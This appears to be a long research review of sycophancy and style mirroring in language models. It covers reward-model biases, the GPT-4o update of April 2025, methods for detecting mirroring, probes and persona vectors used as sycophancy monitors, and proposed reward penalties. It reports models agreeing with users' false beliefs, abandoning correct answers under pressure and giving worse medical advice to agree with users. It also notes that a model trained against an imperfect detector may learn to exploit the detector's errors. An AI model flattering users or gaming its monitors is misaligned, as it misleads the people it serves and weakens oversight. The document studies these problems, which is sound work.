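Reward models fairly often favour a user's wrong answer over the correct one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and other subjects, using only questions on which the model initially gave the correct answer the highest score. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the best model favoured it on 24% of the questions and the worst on 63%.

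The worst model, an older one, seems to have been confused as much as agreeable. When the user suggested the right answer, it agreed only 60% of the time, although it had chosen that answer without help. The second worst looks much more like a model that generally prefers to agree, because it agreed with 58% of wrong suggestions and 99.6% of right ones.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding and deleting a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement. This method worked fairly well for simpler biases, such as a preference for certain answer lengths. For agreement, it could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or causing other problems. This fits the suggestion that reward models learn good and bad agreement together.

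A reward model that favours agreement on some questions does not necessarily produce a chat model that agrees more about everything. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also tested the same reward model with a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies then produced more truthful answers, so without that request, the reward model must sometimes have scored a less truthful reply higher.

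Developers increasingly use general-purpose language models instead of people as judges, and these models may favour agreement more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, each with two versions of an answer, one of which agreed excessively with the user. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, which suggests no strong preference. Reward models chose it about as often as people did, but language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

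The instructions an AI judge follows can strengthen the preference for agreement. For their training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony called for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. When the researchers picked 20 values at random rather than for their likely effect on agreement, emphasising a value sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it. Training with an AI judge can therefore make a model agree more even if human raters never favoured agreement, but it won't always do so.

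### The training stage at which agreement rises

If preference training causes stance mirroring, a model should agree with users more after that stage than before. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested this with multiple-choice questions on 13 versions of open models from five families. Its method explains why studies of this question disagree so much.

Most studies count how often a model changes its answer. That mixes up how strongly the user influenced the model with how sure the model was to begin with. The researchers separated these by measuring the model's lead, the logarithm of how many times more probable its own answer is than the one the user suggests:

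lead = ln(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer)

The "push" is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this lead. Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 80% and answer B 10%, so its lead is ln 8, or about 2.1. The user says, "I think the answer is B", and the probabilities change to 50% for C and 40% for B. The lead is now 0.2, so the push was 1.9. The model still answers C, so counting changed answers would show no influence.

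Post-training made the models' leads about two to 20 times larger. A post-trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even if the user's opinion carries just as much weight.

Writing only "One of the listed options is B" moved the base models towards B at least half as much as attributing answer B to a professor who specialised in the topic. Much of their leaning towards answers suggested in the prompt was therefore hardly agreement. This is to be expected from text prediction, which also makes base models copy the style of a conversation. Since developers build reward models from language models, part of a reward model's bias towards the user's answer could have the same origin.

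The pattern changed when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user wrote only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers, even when they were unsure. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were surest of. If the user named a different answer, post-trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases. Some switched almost as often when nearly certain as when unsure, so they do not seem to have been weighing the user's view as evidence.

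This is good evidence that post-training makes models give in to objections, but much weaker evidence that preference training does. Only two of the five model families had separate versions from before and after preference training. The tendency to give in weakened at that stage in Tülu 3 but strengthened in OLMo 2. The researchers could not compare OLMo 2 with its base model because the base model stopped answering with a letter when the user objected.

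Human preferences could have contributed even in Tülu 3, if its supervised fine-tuning included answers from older chat models that preference training had already made agreeable. The experiment can't test this, because it did not vary the fine-tuning examples. These comparisons also covered only models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

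The best-known case in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. It added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Training with several rewards optimises a weighted mixture of them, so even a signal that only slightly favours agreement can increase it if developers give less weight to the signal that opposed it.

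OpenAI did not detect the update's sycophancy in its tests before release. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company had no specific test for it. Managers had to choose between the testers' misgivings and the favourable results, and they released the update.

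Within two days it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. OpenAI says this change removed much of the harm. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

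Trial users responded well to a model that OpenAI later judged too sycophantic, which is the strongest real-world evidence that users' approval can favour an agreeable assistant. But they may have liked other changes in the same update. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that added or removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

Memory is another possible cause of sycophancy. OpenAI says memory sometimes made it worse, although the company had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by placing a short profile of the user directly before a question. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. A model can therefore mirror a user's opinions more because it has more information about the user, even without further training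 or a change in rewards.

### Length, formatting and tone

Research on style has mostly looked for features that raters or reward models favour in any reply, whoever the user is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested length, lists, jargon and vagueness, as well as sycophancy. It used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature was stronger, with the aim of changing nothing else. To add jargon, for example, the model turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

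The reward models chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the choices of the reward models and the language-model judges conflicted with the human majority in about 39% of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices conflicted with people's more than half the time.

The researchers found a possible source in the data used to train these reward models. When only one of two replies contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model could exaggerate such patterns, or learn to reward jargon itself when people had chosen the reply for its content.

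To reduce the biases, the researchers gave the reward models extra training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. After this training, the reward models still disagreed with people in 32.5% of comparisons, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often people and reward models favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The reward models did about as well as before on a standard test.

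None of this shows mirroring, because the test did not vary how the user wrote. A doctor who writes in medical jargon might well prefer an answer in jargon, while a worried patient might hate it.

The largest study of style in people's votes has the same limitation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how each of several features of an answer was associated with winning, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote it.

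When an answer used more bold text than its rival by a typical margin (one standard deviation), its odds of winning were 11.0% higher, which would mean 52.6% of votes in an otherwise even contest. The increase in odds was 16.8% for variety of vocabulary, or 53.9% of votes, and 8.3% for length. These are correlations, and a better answer may simply need more headings, examples or different words.

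The association with bold text was much weaker when people voted after several exchanges (3.1% higher odds) than after one (15.8%), while the association with varied vocabulary hardly changed. Users decided for themselves whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason to test style mirroring in longer conversations as well as single replies, because people's reactions to style may change as they read more of it.

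Broader descriptions of tone also predict votes, though not very well. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used language models to find traits that distinguish one chat model from another, such as being friendly or formal. In votes between Llama 3 70B and its rivals, these traits predicted the winner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama came across as friendlier and funnier. But voters who like a friendly model may like it just as much when their own message is curt.

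Reward models can also favour the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each reply was of ten different models and compared this with the reply's scores. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. They also found that several newer reward models penalised wordy answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for length. A brief answer to a brief message may therefore score differently depending on the reward model, even if matching the user's length does not itself affect the score.

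### Matching the user's expertise

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) compared the expertise shown by users and by the assistant in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo rated both on a five-step scale from novice to expert. It rated nearly two-thirds of users as novices and 77% of the assistant's contributions as proficient or expert.

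Users wrote more when the assistant's level of expertise was close to their own, an apparent benefit of mirroring, but their estimated satisfaction was no higher. It was higher when the assistant sounded expert, whatever the user's own level, and lower when the assistant seemed less knowledgeable than the user, especially on complex tasks.

The results may conflict because writing more is a poor sign of approval. A beginner who gets a beginner's answer might write three more messages because the conversation is going well, or because the first answer didn't help. The satisfaction scores are also imperfect, because a language model estimated them from the text without any ratings from users. The researchers did not vary the assistant's level, so neither result shows that the level affected how people felt or what they wrote.

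If both patterns were causal, the effect on mirroring would depend on the reward. Training on satisfaction would push an assistant to sound expert with everybody, which would reduce mirroring with beginners. Training on how much people write could increase mirroring without making users happier with the answers. The study is only partly about style, because expertise affects an answer's content as well as how it sounds.

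### Emotional validation

Cheng and colleagues found that preferred advice contains more emotional validation, which they define as reassuring and empathetic language without criticism. This is the best evidence on emotion in preference data. Models used emotional validation in 76% of their answers to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 22% for people.

That is a preference for warmth, and it may even discourage affective mirroring. In one example, a user asks how to stop overthinking when friends don't text back, and GPT-4o answers that it is "completely understandable to feel anxious". An assistant that mirrored the user's emotion would sound anxious itself, whereas reassurance usually sounds calm.

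Angry messages would make a better test, because people may want an ally when they are angry. As with the experiments on copied expressions, the useful comparison would be between a furious reply and a warm but calm one. In this test, both replies would give the same advice.

### A direct test for style mirroring

The studies of formatting, tone and expertise don't show whether people or reward models prefer a reply because its style resembles that of the user's message. The argument that preference training teaches assistants to copy how people write depends on such a preference.

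A reward model can measure how similar a reply is to the prompt without capturing whether it sounds like the user. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models trained on HH-RLHF four extra features, including the similarity between reply and prompt. Together, these features made the models better at predicting people's choices. But the similarity measure compared meaning. A casual answer and a formal one about a rental deposit could be equally close in meaning to a tenant's question, so the measure would do little to show which one sounded like the tenant.

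A direct test of a reward model would need two versions of the same message, one casual and one formal, and two versions of the same answer. The preference for matching is then

(score of casual answer − score of formal answer, after the casual message) − (the same difference, after the formal message)

Suppose the casual answer scores 0.2 points higher after the casual message and 0.2 points lower after the formal one. The result is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, so the reward model favours matching. If the casual answer scores 0.2 points higher after both messages, the result is zero, because the reward model favours casual answers regardless of the message's style.

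Researchers could run the same test on people, ideally with raters who had written the messages themselves. The preference might be slight, as the experiments on copied words suggest, but Shapira and colleagues' analysis shows that strong optimisation can amplify it. If people chose the matching answer 52% of the time, researchers would need roughly 5,000 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. That is a lot for a laboratory, but the French website alone has collected more than 25 times as many votes.

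## How to detect mirroring that seeks approval

A high similarity score, like those Blevins found for ChatGPT, doesn't show that an assistant copies users for approval, because text prediction, the topic, or a request such as "keep it short" can also raise the score.

Researchers would have to vary these causes one at a time to separate them. Published experiments include most of what such a test needs, though they mostly deal with agreement.

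### One request in several versions

The test starts with a request whose right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, a user reports that a mole has grown and changed colour over two months, and asks whether to see a doctor. The answer is yes. The researcher writes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of this request with the same medical facts, varying the style (casual or formal), the user's mood (calm or frightened) and the user's opinion (the mole is probably nothing, it needs checking, or no opinion given). The user never asks for a particular style.

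The assistant answers each version many times. The researcher separately records how casual each reply is, whether the assistant claims to be worried, and whether it advises seeing a doctor or waiting. Comparing casual and formal messages that express the same opinion also shows whether style affects advice. If the assistant advised waiting more often in reply to the casual ones, the change of register would not be harmless.

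It is hard to vary a user's opinion while keeping the facts fixed, because the opinion can itself be evidence. A user who thinks a mole is harmless might have had a similar one checked before. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* includes a useful control for this, in which the user says, "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is B." This hope isn't evidence that B is right, so if it moves a model toward B more than just mentioning B does, the model is probably responding to what the user wants.

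Tests with a follow-up message need other controls. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user state an opinion, challenge the verdict or write a neutral filler line. The filler line shows how often a model changes its verdict just because the conversation continues. The researchers also ran every case with both possible verdicts, so a model that always leaned towards blame would not appear to agree with users.

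Researchers often have a language model write the test messages, and these can vary in unintended ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages, each meant to use a particular tactic such as flattery, hostility or emotional pressure. They gave 210 of them to two AI judges without revealing the intended tactics. Both judges detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of these messages, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23.3%. A frightened version of the mole question could easily come out more casual as well, so people should check the versions before using them.

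A reply's style can also affect how AI judges grade its substance. Making the assistant end with a fixed choice, such as "doctor" or "wait", can avoid this because no judge is needed. *Locating Sycophancy* used multiple-choice letters for this reason. The letter a model ranked highest matched the one it then wrote at least 98.5% of the time, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter.

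### Matched replies and the reward model

The 12 versions show whether an assistant mirrors, but not whether its training rewarded mirroring. To test that, researchers can have a reward model score a casual and a formal version of the same answer, after a casual message and after a formal one, as described earlier. They can test emotion the same way, using a worried reply and a calm one that give identical advice. For opinion, the advice has to differ, so the reward model compares "wait" with "see a doctor" after the user states each opinion.

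It is hard to make two versions of an answer that differ in only one way. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever it was supposed to change. If the formal answer is an original and the casual one is a rewrite, the reward model may score the casual one higher just because it has fewer mistakes.

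Rewriting a reply can itself change its reward score. Reber and colleagues showed this by rewriting replies to the opposite sentiment and back again, which did not restore their original scores. Their solution is to compare two rewrites and ignore the original. For example, a language model makes a formal answer casual, then makes the result formal again, and the researcher compares these two versions. The model has corrected errors in both, so the corrections cancel out.

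The method assumes that rewriting has similar side effects in both directions. This could fail for style, for example if making an answer casual removes a warning and making it formal doesn't put one back. Using the same two answers after both messages gives some further protection, because a defect that always lowers the casual answer's score by 0.3 points doesn't affect the comparison. Hedging is a likely defect of this kind. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty, so a casual rewrite that adds "i think" could lose points for that alone.

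Raters who prefer matching replies may do so because they are easier to understand, not because they are flattering. Researchers could test this by showing each person one of the two replies about the mole and asking what they would do next. If people understood both replies equally well and raters still preferred the matching one, clarity would be an unlikely explanation.

### Checkpoints and selection

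The next step is to give the same 12 versions to the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training and the released model. Base models don't handle chat well, so Yang and colleagues gave theirs a plain question-and-answer format and discarded replies in which the model invented further questions. This makes the base model's results less comparable with the others, so the comparison between the models just before and just after preference training is cleaner.

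A rise in mirroring at that point would show that the preference stage increased it, but not that anyone's approval caused it. The OLMo 3 results in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* are an example. Nobody compared the replies in nearly half of the preference pairs. In those pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

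After training on these pairs, OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers 35% of the time, up from 12%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Someone reading the data would have found almost no sign of this problem. In the full preference dataset, only 11 conversations included a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious examples also had little effect.

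The swap is better evidence of cause than comparing finished checkpoints, because the researchers changed only the labels. To test for mirroring, they could train two copies of a model, one on the ordinary reward and one on a reward that ignores whether the reply matches the user's message.

Best-of-*N* selection is a test that takes less compute. The researcher applies it to the fine-tuned model and checks whether mirroring rises as *N* increases from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. The fine-tuned model doesn't change, so any rise must come from the reward model's choices.

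To check whether the reward model simply scores casual replies higher whatever the user's style, the researcher could score the same replies to a casual message twice, once with the original message and once with its formal version. If the reward model picks casual replies more often with the original, it is responding to the match between the styles of the message and the reply. Outsiders can seldom run such tests on commercial assistants, because companies usually keep their reward models and intermediate checkpoints private.

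### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The first four columns show the mirroring gap, which is how many percentage points more common a feature is in replies to messages that invite it than in replies to messages that don't. The last column shows how many points the reward model adds for a match.

| Feature of the reply | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Fine-tuned model with best-of-16 | Reward for matching |
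|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual wording | 45 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 0.0 |
| Claims to be worried | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Advice to wait | 6 | 5 | 25 | 18 | +0.4 |

After fine-tuning, 50% of replies to casual messages are casual, compared with 20% of replies to formal ones, a gap of 30 points. Before preference training, the assistant advises waiting in 7% of replies to users who think a mole is nothing and 2% of replies to users who want it checked. After preference training, the figures are 25% and nearly zero.

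A similarity score would pick up the casual wording, which is harmless here as long as casual and formal users get the same advice. The wording is also unlikely to come from approval-seeking, because the gap between casual and formal users was largest in the base model, the reward model doesn't favor or penalize it, and neither selection nor preference training increases it.

The assistant now tells one in four users who doubt that they need a doctor that they can wait. Counting function words wouldn't detect this change in advice, but it has the pattern that approval-seeking should produce: it is small before preference training, the reward model gives it higher scores, and selection alone brings out most of it.

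The +0.4 is a difference between two differences, and those two also need checking. In this example, the advice to wait scores 0.15 points higher than the advice to see a doctor when the user thinks the mole is nothing, and 0.25 points lower when the user wants it checked. If it had scored 1.0 and 1.4 points lower, respectively, the reward for matching would still be 0.4, but optimisation would tend to make the bad advice rarer for both groups.

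Real results will probably be less clear. If the reward model favoured matching but mirroring did not rise, another reward might be holding it back, as OpenAI believes its main reward signal did before the April 2025 update. If mirroring rose even though the reward model scored matching and non-matching replies equally, the replies used in training would be a more likely cause, as in OLMo 3. If mirroring disappeared when the user stopped asking for a short answer, the request would explain it, and if it disappeared when the researcher counted only words with a natural alternative, the topic would explain it.

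### How close existing benchmarks come

The nearest existing test of matched style is *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which checks whether a reward model gives the highest score to the reply that suits the prompt. It has four replies to each of 1,097 requests, and the replies differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each reply. For one request, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

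The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested was right in 69.97% of paired comparisons and picked the best of the four replies 49.27% of the time. A model with one fixed favourite style would score 50% and 25%. Reward models therefore adjust to the prompt, but even the best picks the wrong style about half the time when choosing among four.

Users signal which style they want in these prompts, so the benchmark measures useful adaptation rather than unrequested mirroring. A reward model that fails to detect a request for plain language might also fail to detect the hint in lower-case typing, but the two could depend on different cues. Researchers could test this by keeping the four replies and replacing the prompts with one plain question, written in a different style each time.

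Several language models wrote the replies, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models can favour a particular model's style. That bias matters less here because each reply is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three, so consistently favouring one model's replies would pull the scores towards chance rather than inflate them.

Other benchmarks test whether style misleads a reward model, regardless of who the user is. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one built from human votes in which stylistic cues conflict with people's choices. Five reward models matched the voters' choices 20% to 51% of the time, and four did worse than chance. On RM-Bench-Hard, an older test of similar biases, the same models averaged 52.5%. It is therefore risky to use a reward model, or a similar AI judge, to grade the replies in a mirroring test.

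For opinions, the best existing material may be a set of 1,591 pairs of stories from the ELEPHANT test, which Yang and colleagues describe. Each pair describes one dispute from both people's points of view, which helps distinguish an assistant that takes the user's side from one that is lenient with everyone. The pairs still need to be checked for changed facts, because people rarely tell the other side's story in quite the same way.

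### Reading sycophancy from internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of sycophancy inside a model. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers take the average activations for sycophantic replies and subtract the average for non-sycophantic ones, which gives a direction. The further a new reply's activations lie along that direction, the more sycophantic the reply is supposed to be. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, use this idea to monitor and control character traits, including sycophancy. A probe is similar, but is trained on labelled examples to separate the two kinds of reply.

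These directions seem to capture sycophancy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), adding a sycophancy vector to OLMo 3's activations raised the model's judged sycophancy by as much as 42.5 points. Random vectors of the same size, and vectors made from the same data with shuffled labels, lowered it in eight of ten tests.

But a vector can change sycophancy without being a good measure of it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that weren't specific to sycophancy. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although the role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-built one.

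Probes work well on examples like those they were trained on, but less reliably on others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained separate probes for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. Each probe scored above 0.90 on its own kind of sycophancy. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 0.5.

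In Gemma 3 12B, the probes for facts and opinions each also worked on the other kind, scoring 0.87 and 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the probe for facts scored only 0.61 on opinions, and the probe for opinions scored 0.70 on facts. A probe trained on both kinds scored 0.92 on each, so a monitor may need examples of every behaviour it is meant to catch.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found a similar problem in small Llama models. Their five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes trained on one group did poorly on the other. Probes built on the contrast between personas, such as a yes-man and a blunt adviser, transferred better. The test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

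Some reported accuracies are much higher. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that its method sorted examples into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 60.0–63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. But simpler probes scored between 88% and 98%, so most of the advantage may come from using activations rather than from this particular method. The percentages would also fit test sets of just 60 examples, in which 98.3% means one mistake.

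A probe may also respond to tone instead of sycophancy. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of training texts containing the same false claims, and one set scored higher on a sycophancy vector for every claim. The model that wrote that set was told to assert each claim without qualification, so the vector may have picked up the compliant tone. The same doubt applies when Yang and colleagues use a sycophancy direction to score training data. The four highest-scoring datasets for each of their models came from supervised fine-tuning, but they caution that such scores do not prove the data caused the behaviour.

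Warmth makes this kind of mirroring harder to detect. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotions that influence what it writes. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong post that discusses the paper, vectors for "loving", "happy" and "calm" were linked to sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. A monitor based on these emotions would probably flag kind replies along with flattering ones, and it could miss an assistant that mirrors a user's anger.

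Training a model against a probe can also make that probe less reliable, although *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that newly fitted probes could usually still detect the concept.

Researchers could use the mole question to test what a probe responds to. They could put the same reply, which advises waiting, after a message from a user who thinks the mole is nothing and after one from a user who wants it checked. The reply is equally warm and equally bad advice in both cases, but it agrees only with the first user. If the probe scores the reply the same in both cases, it is probably not detecting agreement.

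## How to limit mirroring without losing useful adaptation

Some adaptation is worth keeping, whether or not it wins approval. An assistant should answer a Portuguese message in Portuguese, and explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old in simpler words than it would use for a botanist. It should give a blunt opinion when asked for one, and acknowledge a user's fear or grief.

In each of these cases, the message gives the assistant a good reason to change how it communicates. The tenant who wrote about the deposit loses nothing if the reply is short and in lower case. But the tenant may be wrong about the law, however much they want to be right, and a furious reply might encourage them to send the landlord a letter they will regret.

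An assistant can't always change its manner without changing the content, because a simpler explanation leaves things out. A workable test is whether two users with the same facts and needs but different writing styles would come away with the same idea of what is true and what they can do about it.

### Penalising agreement with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose the most precise remedy for stance mirroring. They require that preference training not make a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. Many models would meet this requirement, including the model as it was before preference training. They choose the one whose replies differ least from those of the model trained without this requirement, so that it keeps as much as possible of what training taught it. They measure the difference with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities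 are.

They prove that only one model fits this description. A developer can obtain it, in theory, by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a user's false belief:

λ = max(0, ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀) / β)

As before, β is the strength of optimisation, *m*₁ is the average weight of agreeing replies, and *m*₀ is the average weight of the other replies. The penalty is zero if training without it would not increase agreement.

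In the earlier worked example, agreeing replies scored 0.2 and the others scored 0, with β at 5. The penalty is ln(2.72)/5 = 0.2, which cancels that advantage, so agreement stays at 40% instead of rising to 64%. The penalty is the same for every agreeing reply to a given prompt, so training still favours the clearer of two agreeing replies and the clearer of two corrections.

The average reward gap can be a poor guide to the right penalty. In the earlier example, where one mirrored reply in ten read like mockery, a developer looking at averages would see nothing to correct, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.38 at β = 5.

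To use the correction, a developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and which replies agree with it. Identifying false beliefs is feasible in arithmetic but much harder in a quarrel between sisters. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's activations. They warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

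In the worked example, suppose the detector misses a quarter of the agreeing replies, perhaps those that agree by leaving out inconvenient facts. With the penalty of 0.2 and β at 5, these subtle replies grow from 10% of all replies to 23%. At β = 10, they reach 45%. Total agreement is then 63%, which is still better than the 83% without any penalty, but the developer can't detect most of it.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps average agreement unchanged, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not train a model with either version. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection. Nobody has shown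 that Shapira and colleagues' minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

The correction also doesn't remove sycophancy that existed before preference training, which made up most of the sycophancy in Yang and colleagues' models. A developer could set a stricter limit, but that might teach the assistant to contradict people.

Developers might also reduce mirroring by having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the replies. This could help if raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. But another rater can't tell whether a reply was clear to the person who asked, so this approach suits questions of fact better than questions of style.

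### Penalising shared emotion

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a penalty for affective mirroring. They argue that adult raters reward replies that validate a distressed user, and that teenagers who get such replies may not learn to calm themselves. Their corrected reward is

*R* = *R*(helpful) − λ × max(0, sim(*E*(*x*), *E*(*y*)) − τ)

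Here *x* is the user's message and *y* is the reply. *E* is a program that turns the sentiment of a text into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar the two lists are, with a maximum of 1. The suggested values are λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, so similarity up to 0.3 is not penalized. The penalty therefore discourages a model from closely matching the user's mood without rewarding it for opposing that mood.

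Suppose a user is terrified before an exam. A reply that sounds terrified too, with a similarity of 0.8, gets a penalty of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05. A calm reply with a similarity of 0.2 gets no penalty.

A penalty of 0.05 is small. If people chose the terrified reply 55% of the time, the penalty would shrink its reward advantage from 0.2 to 0.15. At β = 5, such replies would then rise from 40% to 59%, compared with 64% without the penalty. The penalty can never exceed 0.07, so it could cancel a preference for mirrored emotion only if people chose those replies in no more than about 52% of comparisons. These figures assume rewards are on the log-odds scale used earlier, and a developer using a different scale would need a different λ.

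The proposal is untested. Jiao and colleagues plan to have experts judge 500 pairs of replies, then try the system on simulated users and finally on adolescents. The evidence for their premise is also weak, because Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that raters like emotional replies, but that evidence is about reassurance rather than mirroring.

A more basic objection is that the formula would punish ordinary sympathy. Suppose a user writes that their father has died, and consider three replies with invented but plausible similarities:

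| Reply | Similarity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "I am devastated. I can't stop crying." | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| "I'm so sorry. That is a terrible loss." | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| A list of documents needed to register a death | 0.2 | 0 |

The penalty is nearly the same for the absurd reply and the kind one, and it is smaller for the list. Raising λ to make the penalty effective would also put the kind reply further behind the list. The same problem arises with good news. If someone says they passed the exam, "Congratulations, that's wonderful!" might have a similarity of 0.9 and lose 0.06, while a flat acknowledgement loses nothing.

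Jiao and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They would add a classifier that estimates how agitated the user is. If the estimate is high, extra instructions would make the model avoid emotional adjectives and unconditional validation; otherwise, it could show normal warmth. But the classifier only changes the finished model's instructions, and the training penalty still applies to every message, so the objection remains. The classifier also makes the assistant most reserved with the most distressed users. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and call for safety overrides in a crisis.

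It would be better to target replies that claim to share the user's emotion or that intensify it. Developers could train on pairs that rank a warm, calm reply above a furious one with the same advice. Since both replies acknowledge the user's anger, this would teach the model to acknowledge anger without sharing or intensifying it, a distinction that a similarity score misses.

### Correcting the reward model

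Developers can try to remove a bias from the reward model itself instead of adding a penalty. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* showed that extra training pairs can do this. Producing those pairs takes time and data. Two recent methods edit a finished reward model instead.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons (individual units in the reward model) whose activity rises or falls with a superficial feature of the reply. When the model scored new replies, they fixed each of these neurons at its median value so that it could no longer respond to the feature. They tested two reward models and edited fewer than 2% of the neurons.

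One of the five features, the share of a reply's words that also appear in the user's message, is close to style mirroring. When the unedited reward models picked the best and worst of several replies, the best one had the larger share of the user's words about 55% of the time. That is a slight preference for repeated wording, but staying on topic could explain it, and the best and worst replies also differed in quality.

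The edit hardly changed this preference, which went from 55.5% to 56.0% in one model and from 54.6% to 54.2% in the other. The preference didn't have much effect on behaviour either. A Gemma model shared 27% of its words with the user's message before training on these choices and 27–29% afterwards, with or without the edit. Repeating the user's wording can also make an answer easier to follow, so it isn't obvious that developers should suppress it.

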